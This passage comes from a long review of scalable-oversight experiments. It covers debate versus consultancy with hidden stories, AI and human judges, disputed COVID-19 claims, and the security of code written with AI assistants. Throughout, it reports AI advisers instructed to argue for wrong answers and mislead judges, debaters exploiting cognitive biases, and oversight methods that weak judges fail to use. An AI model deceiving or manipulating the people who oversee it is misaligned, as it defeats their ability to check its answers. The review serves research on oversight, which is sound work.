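In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found HLE and LAB-Bench questions online in full. The researchers stopped collecting HLE data early and spent the time on other question sets. They kept LAB-Bench because participants could find only a few of its questions, and asked people not to look at the answers. That relies on honesty, and even an honest participant could receive a Deep Research report that drew on a page containing the answer. This is another possible reason why novices with AI did so well on HLE.

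The main result holds despite these leaks. The answer keys for the other six sets were not public, and novices with AI still scored higher than novices without it, by 28% to 5% on the virology set and 41% to 10% on the human pathogen set. However, outside researchers can't check private answer keys for mistakes. Rewording published questions, as Recchia and colleagues did, lets others check the source, but researchers have to reword the questions again whenever someone posts the new version.

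## Judging arguments about a passage the judge cannot read

Answers to expert questions can leak onto the web, but a question about a long story stays hard for anyone who cannot read the story. Hidden-passage experiments rely on this. A participant, called the judge, chooses between two answers to a question about a story they cannot read. Advisers who have read the story try to convince the judge with arguments and short quotations. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for whichever answer the researchers assign, right or wrong. In a debate, two advisers argue for different answers.

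The questions usually come from QuALITY, the set that Bowman and colleagues used with a time limit. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, 2023) used the science-fiction stories in QuALITY, which average about 27,700 characters. They kept questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story and every reader with unlimited time got right. Of the four options, they kept the right answer and the wrong one that careful readers had found most tempting.

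The answer key is dependable because three to five people with unlimited time all chose the same answer to each question, but it still has some mistakes. The advisers, who had also read the stories, thought the key was wrong in about 3% of debates and arguable in another 10%. Michael and colleagues estimate that even a judge who understood everything would agree with the key only about 92.5% of the time.

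The competence gap is also easier to control than a gap in expertise, because few people know the plot of an obscure story from the 1950s. At the start of 91% of debates, judges gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. After that, they learned about the text only through the advisers, and software marked the quotations that matched the story word for word. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, point out that without verified quotations an adviser could invent a plot to support the wrong answer.

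Michael and colleagues allowed each debater 750 characters a turn, at most 250 of them quoted, so one round revealed no more than about 1.8% of the story. After every round, judges gave a new probability for each answer and decided whether to continue. Their score was the base-2 logarithm of their final probability for the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued. A judge who stopped at once with 50% scored −1. Before the deduction, a judge who was 90% confident scored about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong. The deduction discouraged judges from continuing until the debaters had quoted most of the story.

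### One question argued two ways

Michael and colleagues published transcripts about *The Cool War*, a story in which a Russian spy called Pashkov sells small arms to two Cuban agents. The judge had to decide why. According to the answer key, Pashkov wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans. The wrong answer was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

In the consultancy, a human consultant had to argue for the wrong answer. The consultant's best evidence was a remark Pashkov makes to the Cubans: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge asked for more evidence of Pashkov's motives, and then asked what a dishonest adviser would cite for the other answer. The consultant mentioned that the police later catch the Cubans with the arms, but called the scapegoat answer a tough sell and never quoted the scene in which Pashkov frames them. The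 judge also asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't help. After the consultant's 11 speeches, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, but suspected the consultant was hiding something.

In the debate, the adviser with the wrong answer used the same remark. The opponent quoted a report of the arrest, in which the Cubans say a "fat little Russian" framed them. The judge overlooked this quotation's mention of small arms and at first gave the wrong answer 70%. When the opponent pointed this out in the next round, the judge moved to 60% for the right answer and asked how the framing worked. The opponent then quoted the passage where Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and noted that this happens after the conversation about disturbances. The judge ended the debate after three rounds, 99% confident in the right answer.

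The judge in the consultancy suspected that evidence was missing but didn't know what to ask for, while the opponent in the debate had read the story and did know. Michael and colleagues chose this example to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't show how often debate helps.

### Early experiments that found no benefit

Two earlier experiments had found that opposing arguments did not help. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues paid writers to argue for the right or the wrong answer to QuALITY questions in up to 500 characters, with up to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to answer each question. Depending on the condition, they saw only the story, the story and the quotations, or the story, the quotations and the arguments.

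About half the questions had a wrong option that had tempted both hurried and careful readers. On these, workers scored 68% with the story alone, 73% with quotations and 72% with quotations and arguments. Finding the relevant lines for people seems to have helped them, but also explaining why the lines mattered did not seem to help further.

The arguments in that experiment included no rebuttals, which could explain why they added nothing. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore hired writers to produce counter-arguments for *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). The 16 judges had up to five minutes for each decision and could abstain. Judges who read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72% of the time and wrong 21%. With only quotations, they were right 75% of the time and wrong 18%. The difference was not statistically reliable.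 When the researchers changed the incentives to favour abstaining below 75% confidence, judges were wrong about 13% of the time with or without arguments.

Michael and colleagues changed several things at once, any of which could explain why debate helped in the later experiment. Parrish and colleagues' judges could skim the story and ignore the advisers, and about a quarter of the 91 workers surveyed after the first experiment said they mistrusted the arguments. Michael and colleagues' judges had unlimited time but saw only what the advisers quoted. They could also ask questions and continue the debate for as long as they liked, so an adviser who made a misleading claim always risked an answer from the opponent. The accuracy figures are not directly comparable, because the judges had different access to the story.

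### Human and AI advisers

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people to act as both advisers and judges, 12 of them undergraduates on New York University's debating team. They also used OpenAI's GPT-4 as an adviser, but all the judges were people. Across 413 debates and consultancies, the results were:

| Advisers | Judges' accuracy | Calibration error | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 84% | 11 points | 2.7 |
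| Human consultancy | 74% | 17 points | 4.0 |
| AI debate | 78% | 16 points | 3.8 |
| AI consultancy | 80% | 17 points | 4.2 |

Judges did better with human debates than with human consultancies, even though the debates revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%). Michael and colleagues suggest that judges can believe a claim in a debate if the opponent fails to refute it, whereas a consultant needs to back everything up with quotations.

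The ten-point lead of human debate over human consultancy is only moderately strong evidence that debate helps. If debate made no difference, a lead this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time, and that calculation treats every session as independent, although several shared a story or a question. The researchers also added consultancies late in the project, when the mix of judges had changed. After they adjusted for who was judging, the difference was still significant, but only just.

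Human consultants with the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time, but GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Michael and colleagues think this is because judges could spot GPT-4's clumsy lies, but could never be sure it was honest when they hadn't spotted one. GPT-4 also repeated itself more than people did. About a quarter of the text it quoted in consultancies, and a third in debates, had already appeared, compared with 2–3% for people. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the finding that AI advisers are bad at arguing for wrong answers is probably the most outdated in the study.

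Judges were best calibrated in human debates, but in all four conditions they were overconfident when they reported 90–100% confidence. In human debates, they were right 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure. When they were less than 90% confident, they tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. They learned the correct answer after every session, and some discussed their mistakes in group meetings, so people without such feedback might be less well calibrated.

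The researchers also examined the wrong verdicts, about 25 each in human debates and human consultancies. In 46% of those debates, the adviser with the right answer had failed to use important evidence. In 52% of the consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence from a consultant who was hiding it. The researchers infer that more skilled advisers would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Human debate was six points more accurate than AI debate, which fits that inference, but the difference could be due to chance.

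### Making the AI advisers more persuasive

Khan and colleagues tested this idea by making AI advisers more persuasive. Their strongest adviser was GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument. A second copy of the model, which could not see the story, chose the version most likely to persuade a judge. Advisers argued for three rounds, and the researchers capped each transcript at 900 words so that debates would not give judges more to read.

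The researchers picked the 21 human judges from a group of 30 for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well, without using the answer key. The judges made 953 judgements on 47 questions and got no feedback after their training. They were right 88% of the time in debates and 78% in consultancies. In a separate test, people who saw only the question and the two answers scored 60%, so some answers were guessable, but the competence gap was still large.

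In half the debates, the judge could question the advisers. In the rest, the judge read a finished transcript. Judges were equally accurate in both, which is surprising because the judge's questions seemed useful in the debate about Pashkov. One possible explanation is that the opposing adviser may raise the important points without being asked. Also, 81% of the judges who filled in a survey said they relied mostly on quotations.

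As the researchers made the advisers more persuasive, AI judges became more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. Human judges also did worse in debates between weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, although they saw different questions in that test. The trend is encouraging, but newer models have since surpassed all of these. Khan and colleagues caution that training had made these models inclined to be honest, and that debate might not work as well with models that are good at deceiving people.

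Judges had better Brier scores in debates than in consultancies. Khan and colleagues interpret this as better calibration, but the higher accuracy in debates would improve the scores even if calibration were the same. Their comparison of stated confidence with accuracy is more informative and shows that judges in debates were underconfident. Judges gave 65% of their verdicts on finished debates with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those verdicts were right. The other verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time.

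Judges' accuracy varied most when the consultant argued for the wrong answer. With truthful consultants, it varied about as little as it did in debates. In 74% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from the consultant. A judge who is trusting, or doesn't think of the right question, will do badly with a misleading consultant but well with a truthful one. In a debate, even a trusting judge sees the other side's evidence.

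Some of the difference in spread is probably chance. Each judge made about 45 judgements, including about 23 on debates and 11 on consultants arguing for the wrong answer. If judges did as well with truthful consultants as in debates, they seem to have been right about 68% of the time with those arguing for the wrong answer. The standard error for one judge would then be about 14 points with these consultants and 7 in debates, so judges of equal skill would still have appeared to vary twice as much with the consultants as in debates.

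### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Both studies compared debate with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case for AI trained on human approval. The design also makes each answer equally likely to be right at the start, as in a debate. But a judge who always deferred to the consultant would be right only 50% of the time, far less often than someone who always deferred to a good chatbot.

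Michael and colleagues' figures show how much this choice matters. Judges believed human consultants with the wrong answer 40% of the time and must have believed those with the right answer about 88% of the time to reach 74% overall. If the consultants had argued for the right answer nine times in ten and judges had behaved the same way, the judges would have been right about 85% of the time. That is slightly more than the 84% in human debates, but less than the 90% they would have scored by accepting every answer.

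Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that assigned consultancy is a poor benchmark because beating it shows little more than that hearing both sides is better than hearing one side that is wrong half the time. They also reject the alternative of letting the AI choose its answer and measuring the judge's accuracy. They imagine a method, OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the AI. Because current models usually choose the right answer, OpenTrust would score higher than methods that let a weak judge overrule a strong AI, although it involves no supervision.

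They propose measuring how much better an AI does by arguing for the truth. Suppose a judge gives 80% to the AI's answer when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The score is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. OpenTrust scores zero because the judge believes both answers completely. Using the share of judges persuaded in place of the judge's probability gives rough scores for Michael and colleagues' results. Human consultancy scores about 0.8 and human debate about 1.7, so human debate has the advantage on this measure as well as on judge accuracy. With GPT-4 as the adviser, consultancy scores about 1.7 and debate about 1.3, because GPT-4 was so unconvincing when it argued for a wrong answer.

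Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with an AI judge and advisers that sometimes had a calculator. Debate did best, and consultancy did worse than letting the judge answer alone. The demonstration was small and included no human judges. The measure also assumes that researchers can instruct today's models to mislead people as well as a truly deceptive AI would.

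Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that developers can safely let an AI choose its own answer if they train it to be as convincing as possible. Recchia and colleagues used open consultancy in their web-research experiment. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, call it a cleaner baseline because the consultant never has to defend an answer it would not endorse. But the results depend on how often current models choose the truth, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that this rate may not carry over to future models.

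Another way to make the comparison fairer is to give the judge both sides without letting the two sides respond to each other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports results for this design, called double consultancy, with an AI judge. On easy questions, the judge was right 82.5% of the time with debate, 82.2% with double consultancy and 73.5% with a single consultant. On hard questions, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Hearing both sides therefore accounted for nearly all of debate's advantage over a single consultant on easy questions and more than half of it on hard ones.

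### What the quotations contribute

The advisers may help the judge mainly by finding the right lines in the story. Khan and colleagues tested this by giving AI judges quotations only, arguments only, or both. The judges were most accurate with quotations only and least accurate with arguments only, because arguments helped advisers defend wrong answers. Similarly, Parrish and colleagues found that people did as well with quotations alone as with quotations and arguments.

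Elasky and colleagues note that debate helps less when judges can see the passage, which also suggests that much of the benefit comes from finding evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a similar warning that verified quotations and private access to the text limit what QuALITY experiments can show about debate. Because most medical knowledge can't be quoted this way, results from hidden passages probably overstate how much debate would help a patient.

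Opponents may also fail to protect judges from persuasive tricks. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people judged AI debates about mystery stories they could not see, and some debaters used arguments designed to exploit a cognitive bias. In those debates, 62% (121 of 196) of the judges who explained their decision sided with the debater using such an argument. A share that far from 50% would be very unlikely if the bias had no effect and the two sides were otherwise equally convincing. About a third of the judges gave no explanation, so the figure for everyone could be different.

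In their explanations, the judges rarely cited physical evidence and relied more on who had the opportunity to commit the crime and how the characters behaved. Those who relied on opportunity were right 41% of the time, and those who relied on behaviour 29%. No type of reasoning protected them from the biased arguments.

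## Judging debates when expertise, not a text, is missing

The judge of the debate about Pashkov could work out what the passage about the invoice in the stolen car meant once an opponent had quoted it. A judge who lacks expertise may not understand the evidence even after seeing it. Suppose two advisers disagree about whether a drug is safe for someone with weak kidneys, and one quotes the correct figure for how fast the body clears it. The judge can confirm the figure but still not know whether it is high or whether it applies to this patient.

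A missing text would answer some expert questions. For example, a dictionary entry for *klaku* would have settled the Lojban translation in Recchia and colleagues' experiment. But in most disputes in surgery or physics, no single quotation would settle the question for someone who has never studied the subject, and that person may not recognise the decisive point when an adviser makes it.

### Debates in which nothing is hidden

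Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both situations with AI models in place of human judges. Two copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judges ranged from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In three of the nine tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see. In the other six, which included school mathematics, logic, GPQA and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

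The table shows whether judges did better after a debate than when they answered alone. The last column covers the five text-only tasks.

| Judge | Article hidden | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | slightly better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | better | no reliable difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | better | worse |

When nothing was hidden from the judges, the only gain from debate was for GPT-3.5. A gain that large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if debate made no difference, which is weak evidence when four judges were tested. Even on the article tasks, every judge did best when the researchers gave it the article. Judges did better with debate than with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer half the time, but on many tasks they also did better with no help than with the consultant.

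The researchers read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve came from a logic task in which the judge has to follow a chain of simple statements, such as "Fae is a cat," to a conclusion about Fae. In 11 of the 12, the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument, but the judge failed to use that correction. A hidden-passage experiment would rarely show this failure, because the main difficulty there is getting the evidence in front of the judge.

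Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose its own answer. On the text tasks with nothing hidden, it chose correctly 84% of the time. A lone consultant convinced judges about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so their verdicts did little more than repeat its choice. With an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected more of the right ones. Under the break-even rule, judges improve on an AI that is right 84% of the time only if they are more than five times as likely to reject a wrong choice as a right one. Weaker judges were less accurate with the opponent than without.

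These models date from 2024, but a newer experiment on harder questions also found that weak judges got little from debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 cases from GPQA, HLE and a similar collection in which two strong models disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were two much weaker models, which scored about 20% alone. After a debate they scored 49.2%, no better than choosing between the two answers at random. They scored 57.0% after reading each model's arguments separately.

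Jiang and colleagues proposed a different method, in which the two models look for the main point behind their disagreement and may change their answers. Judges scored 62.1% with this method, but it is hard to credit them with the improvement, because the two models came to agree in at least 96% of cases. One of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers the models agreed on. Always accepting the answer of the more accurate model in each pair would have scored 64.6%. The method also assumes that the models are honest, which is one of the things a supervisor would need to find out.

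Debate can help even when nothing is hidden from the judge, if the judge can check the arguments. Elasky and colleagues gave AI judges programming and logic problems with a stronger model's answer, and added a critic that could agree or disagree with that answer. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested its objections against the problem. In the other two, judges did much less checking of their own once a critic had spoken. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. A layperson hearing two doctors disagree is in much the same position as the judges who checked less.

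### Disputed claims about COVID-19

Unlike AI judges, people often come to a debate with opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans about COVID-19 and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. These participants judged whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral particles than surgical masks. The answer key came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles.

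Each judge gave an answer and a confidence rating, then took part in three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, which argued for the truth about half the time. The AI advisers could cite both reliable and unreliable web sources, but the judges could not open them. The judges therefore lacked documents as well as expertise, though they could question the advisers.

Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and slipped from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies, in which people heard from a single adviser. Debate raised accuracy by about seven points among both people with mainstream views and sceptics. Consultancy lowered it from 63% to 56% among people with mainstream views and raised it from 59% to 64% among sceptics. But this difference in how the groups responded to consultancy could easily have arisen by chance, according to a statistical model that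 allowed for repeated judgements by the same 68 people.

The figures for the consultancies are the more revealing ones, because they show how much the judges gave way:

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the judge already agreed | 135 | 100% | 89.6% |
| True, and the judge disagreed | 83 | 0% | 74.7% |
| False, and the judge already agreed | 90 | 0% | 18.9% |
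| False, and the judge disagreed | 140 | 100% | 49.3% |

Half the people who had the right answer abandoned it when the consultant argued against it. Across all four rows, judges ended up agreeing with about 84% of true positions and 63% of false ones. In Michael and colleagues' experiment with hidden stories, human consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded judges 40% of the time. The comparison is loose because the advisers and questions were different. But a judge of a story could reasonably suspect a consultant who produced no quotation, whereas a consultant can find web sources for almost any claim about COVID-19.

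The judges rejected false positions about 2.3 times as often as true ones. At that rate, someone who always believed the AI would do better than the judges if the AI were right more than about 70% of the time.

Judges were also overconfident, and more so after consultancy. Their Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, better than the consultancy result. Rahman and colleagues also measured how far confidence moved towards the truth, counting confidence in a wrong answer as negative. Debate moved both sceptics and people with mainstream views about 15 points towards the truth. Consultancy moved sceptics 7 points towards it and people with mainstream views 13 points away from it.

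The 0-to-100 confidence scale may partly explain the poor Brier scores. A guess on a true-or-false question has a 50% chance of being right, but many people would rate their confidence in a guess near 0. If researchers treat that rating as a probability, the guesser gets a worse score, on average, than someone who says 50%. This affects both debates and consultancies, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score by itself.

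### Little-known science and judges chosen for their beliefs

Judges in the COVID-19 study were right more than 60% of the time before receiving any advice. Carro, Mester and colleagues wanted judges who knew less, so in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* they used ten scientific and technical subjects that few people follow, such as mirror life, nuclear fusion and supersonic aircraft. They analysed judgements from 507 people recruited online. Each person saw one debate or one consultancy, or joined a group discussion after a debate. The advisers were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

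The researchers first asked which of two general statements was true, for example whether humans have built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then presented two specific statements. In this example, one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market, and the other was that it paid for exploratory research and gave up. Judges chose one and rated their confidence, read three rounds of argument, and chose again.

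The specific statements depend on the general ones. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist will probably doubt that anyone banned them. People with the wrong general belief therefore tend to start with the wrong specific answer, and researchers can set the group's starting accuracy by choosing how many of them to include. Carro and colleagues aimed for roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs, and randomly removed responses when one group was too large. In the main debate condition, the 47 people with the right general belief started at 62% accuracy and the 45 with the wrong one at 20%, for an average of 41%.

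This shows whether debate corrects mistakes or leads people to abandon correct answers. But the average gain then depends on the mix of judges. People with the wrong belief gained 24 points and the others gained 9. If four in five judges had held the right belief, the same changes would have raised the average from about 53% to 65%, a gain of 12 points rather than 16. In the COVID-19 study, by contrast, choosing judges by belief hardly affected the starting point, since both groups began at about 60%. People cannot tell from their general opinion about the pandemic whether a particular claim about masks is true.

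These are the results for people who judged alone:

| | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58 | 68 |
| Debate, then a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53 | 57 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57 | 73 |

After debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if debate pushed people equally in both directions, and the result remains significant after the researchers' correction for multiple tests. After consultancy, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

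With 92 people, the standard error on the final score of 57.6% is about five points, so the true figure could be 50%, the score for guessing. Debate probably corrected more people than it misled, but these results don't show that it made people good judges of the subject. The comparison with consultancy is less certain than it looks in the table. The two groups' final scores differ by nine points, with a standard error of almost eight. Their gains differ by 19 points, about twice the standard error, but the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. Within the groups of about 45 people who shared a general belief, no gain was statistically reliable.

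Confidence rose in both conditions. After consultancy, it rose by 16 points while accuracy fell slightly, so the gap between confidence and accuracy widened from 6 points to 25. After debate, the gap narrowed from 17 points to 10, and confidence became a useful guide to accuracy. Of the people who read a debate and judged alone or before a discussion with others, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. A supervisor who acted only on those confident verdicts would still be wrong about a quarter of the time.

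The related question tested whether people had learned more than the answer to the debated question. For instance, they read a debate about the American ban, then judged a pair of statements about a crash in 2000. They were right 58% of the time, almost the same as people tested on the debated question. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over, but the data are too sparse to show this. An accuracy of 58% is not reliably better than guessing, and the difference between the two conditions could be as large as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other. The test was also fairly easy to pass, because anyone who learns from the debate that Concorde carried passengers can use that fact on both questions.

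### Combining several judges

The researchers then grouped people who had read the same debate into 72 sets of three, on paper only, and counted their votes. Majority votes were right 43% of the time before the debate and 63% after it. When each vote was weighted by the judge's confidence, the figures were 46% and 65%. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in only two more groups than the simple majority, so this evidence gives little reason to prefer it.

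Voting produced a larger gain than single judges made partly because it magnifies whatever accuracy the voters have. If three independent judges are each right with probability *a*, their majority is right with probability

*a*³ + 3*a*²(1 − *a*).

When each judge's accuracy rises from 45% to 58%, the majority's accuracy rises from 42.5% to about 62%, so a gain of 13 points per judge becomes a gain of about 19 points for the group. Voting lowers accuracy whenever most judges start out mistaken, which is quite likely on subjects with a popular misconception.

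Group discussion did not improve accuracy. In another condition, 127 people read a debate, answered, and then talked in small online groups for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63% before the discussion and 62% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

AI judges gave much weaker results. Without any instructions about what to believe, most of the larger models already chose the right statement about 85% of the time or more, presumably because the facts were in their training data. Debate reliably improved only GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance, and that of the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%, a drop too large to attribute to chance. When the researchers instructed models to hold the wrong general belief, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 4% to 20% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from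 13% to 8%. These instructions are a poor substitute for a mistaken belief, because a model that sticks to its answer may only be following them.

Rahman and colleagues had found AI judges more promising. After debates, GPT-4o models that imitated the human participants' backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the people. Knowledge from training could explain much of that lead too, so neither study shows how well an AI judge would do on a subject its training didn't cover.

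### Is a hidden text an artificial barrier?

Kenton and colleagues argue that withholding a text limits the judge artificially, because a highly capable AI would probably exceed people in reasoning, knowledge and creativity as well as in what it has read. Jiang and colleagues also object that missing information is a poor proxy for missing ability. The objection is strong for debate, because the AI judges' clearest gains came from the tasks with a hidden article.

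Hidden texts do have a more reliable answer key. The researchers drew the statements about little-known science from their own reading of reliable sources, and no specialist checked them. One statement marked true is that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, but whether it is true depends on what counts as an organ. When the effect of debate is only eight or sixteen points, a few doubtful answers in the key matter a good deal.

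The barrier in experiments with hidden stories also exists in real life. A company director may have no time to read a thousand pages of contracts but could easily understand a quoted clause. The hidden-story experiments resemble that director's situation more closely than the experiments about mirror life do.

GPQA allows a compromise because its questions come with experts' explanations of the answers. Kenton and colleagues tested the questions both with a hidden explanation that debaters could quote and with nothing to quote. Running both versions with human judges would show how much a genuine quotation helps someone who may not understand it.

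## Hidden tests and security audits of code written with AI

Someone who has never studied surgery cannot test an AI's claim about an operation, but anyone with a computer can run a program written by an AI. However, the program can pass every test its author thinks of and still let an attacker in. Researchers can therefore let participants test their code as much as they like and still keep the answer key hidden from them.

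Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, asked 58 students to write a shopping-list program in the programming language C over two weeks. Half had a coding assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. One second-year student needed a function that writes out an item as a line of text, and submitted the assistant's suggestion unchanged after it passed the student's tests. But the code never checked whether the text would fit into the memory reserved for it, so a long enough item name would overwrite the data stored next to it. Trying the function on ordinary groceries might not have revealed the mistake. This type of error ranked first on a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

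### What tests catch and what auditors catch

Sandoval and colleagues gave students 11 tests and hid another 43, many of which used unusual or invalid inputs. Scoring is automatic and reproducible. The extra tests have to stay hidden because people who can see a test can write code that passes it without solving the general problem.

In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) gave 25 people, mostly graduate students, two problems in C, a sign-in function and code to carry out a file of transactions. Participants could run a basic test but never saw an advanced one with more complicated inputs. Across both problems, 12 of the 38 solutions that passed the basic test failed the advanced one.

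Passing both kinds of test is still weak evidence that a program is secure. Two auditors read every transaction program, looking for 12 types of flaw, and the security score was the percentage of types they did not find. The ten transaction programs that passed both tests averaged about 58 out of 100, and two of them contained eight of the 12 flaws. The only solution in the study to score 100 did not compile, so it could not run. Asare and colleagues left out solutions that failed the basic test because a program that does not work can score well simply by doing too little to be insecure.

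An audit takes far more work than a test suite. Asare and colleagues tried CodeQL, an automatic scanner, but it missed every flaw in their trial samples. Sandoval and colleagues found that scanners raised too many false alarms and missed too much. Three of the researchers spent 66 person-hours reading the students' programs together, without knowing which students had used AI. Auditors can find flaws that nobody thought to write a test for, but they have to decide which types of flaw to look for and how serious each flaw is. Two auditors sometimes disagree about the same program.

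### Early studies of people writing code with AI

For *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) recruited 47 people, mostly students. They randomly gave 33 an assistant based on a stronger version of Codex, and the other 14 worked without AI. Everyone could use the web. Participants had up to two hours for six short tasks, each with a common security mistake to avoid. The researchers dropped one task because its wording proved too vague. Two raters classified each solution to the remaining five tasks, and three authors settled disagreements by majority.

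The table shows the share of participants whose solution the raters judged secure:

| Task | With AI (33 people) | Without AI (14 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a message | 21% | 43% |
| Add a digital signature to a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text, in C | 21% | 14% |

People with AI did worse on the first four tasks. On the encryption task, raters judged 51% of their solutions outright insecure, compared with 14% of those written without AI. On the signature task, one participant fixed a missing line in the assistant's code, wrote some tests and submitted the code after it passed them, but the signature was insecure, though correct.

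Perry and colleagues call the overall difference significant, but their evidence is weaker than that. Each person in the group without AI accounts for seven percentage points. When the researchers adjusted for participants' background, access to AI roughly halved the odds of a secure solution across the tasks. If AI had no effect, a difference that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, and no single task passed their correction for multiple tests. The paper's text says that 7% of people without AI left the database open to attack, compared with 36% of people with AI, but the full breakdown for the group without AI adds up to 21%. If 21% is correct, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

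Participants also rated how secure they thought each solution was. On all five tasks, people with AI rated their own work higher on average than people without it. The gap looks largest among people whose encryption code was insecure. Those with AI rated their solutions 3.5 on average and those without AI rated theirs 2.0, but the second average comes from only two people. Within the AI group, people who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less. Distrust may have made them more careful, or they may have come to distrust it after finding a flaw.

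Sandoval and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion. They tested whether students with AI wrote severe flaws at a rate more than 10% higher than students without it, a margin borrowed from medical trials. They narrowly ruled this out when they counted flaws per line of code in functions that compiled (p = 0.04). For functions that also passed the visible tests, the result just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06).

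In functions that passed the visible tests, students with AI had a 22% lower average rate of severe flaws per line, but they had 2.24 severe flaws per function, compared with 2.14 for the other students. A per-line rate falls when people write the same function at greater length, even if it has the same flaws. Students with AI also finished more functions, so their compiling code contained 451 severe flaws, compared with 290 in the other students' code. Both groups averaged more than two severe flaws per function that passed, so the visible tests offered little protection against them.

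Asare and colleagues found no reliable difference either. Each participant solved two problems, one with GitHub Copilot and one without. On the sign-in problem, the median security score was 82 in both conditions. On the harder transaction problem, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without. They suggest that people struggling with a hard problem settle for anything that works, while the quality of Copilot's suggestions stays the same. They may be right, but with so few participants, a difference of this size could easily be chance. Of the 17 people who produced working solutions to both problems, eight wrote the more secure one with Copilot and nine without.

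The three results conflict less than they seem to. The C task was the only one on which Perry and colleagues saw no sign of harm, and the other two teams used only C. Several of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on a single choice, such as which software library to use, so one bad suggestion could decide the outcome. The students writing the shopping list instead had to guard against bad inputs in many functions, which people forget to do with or without AI. All three studies used assistants that are now several generations out of date.

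### Newer assistants and professional developers

For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 professional developers through a freelancing site. Each developer solved one task with Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. The easier task was to open an encrypted connection to a server, and the harder one was to make a desktop program get a user's permission to count the unread messages in their Gmail inbox. The researchers told all the developers that they would assess the code's security as well as whether it worked.

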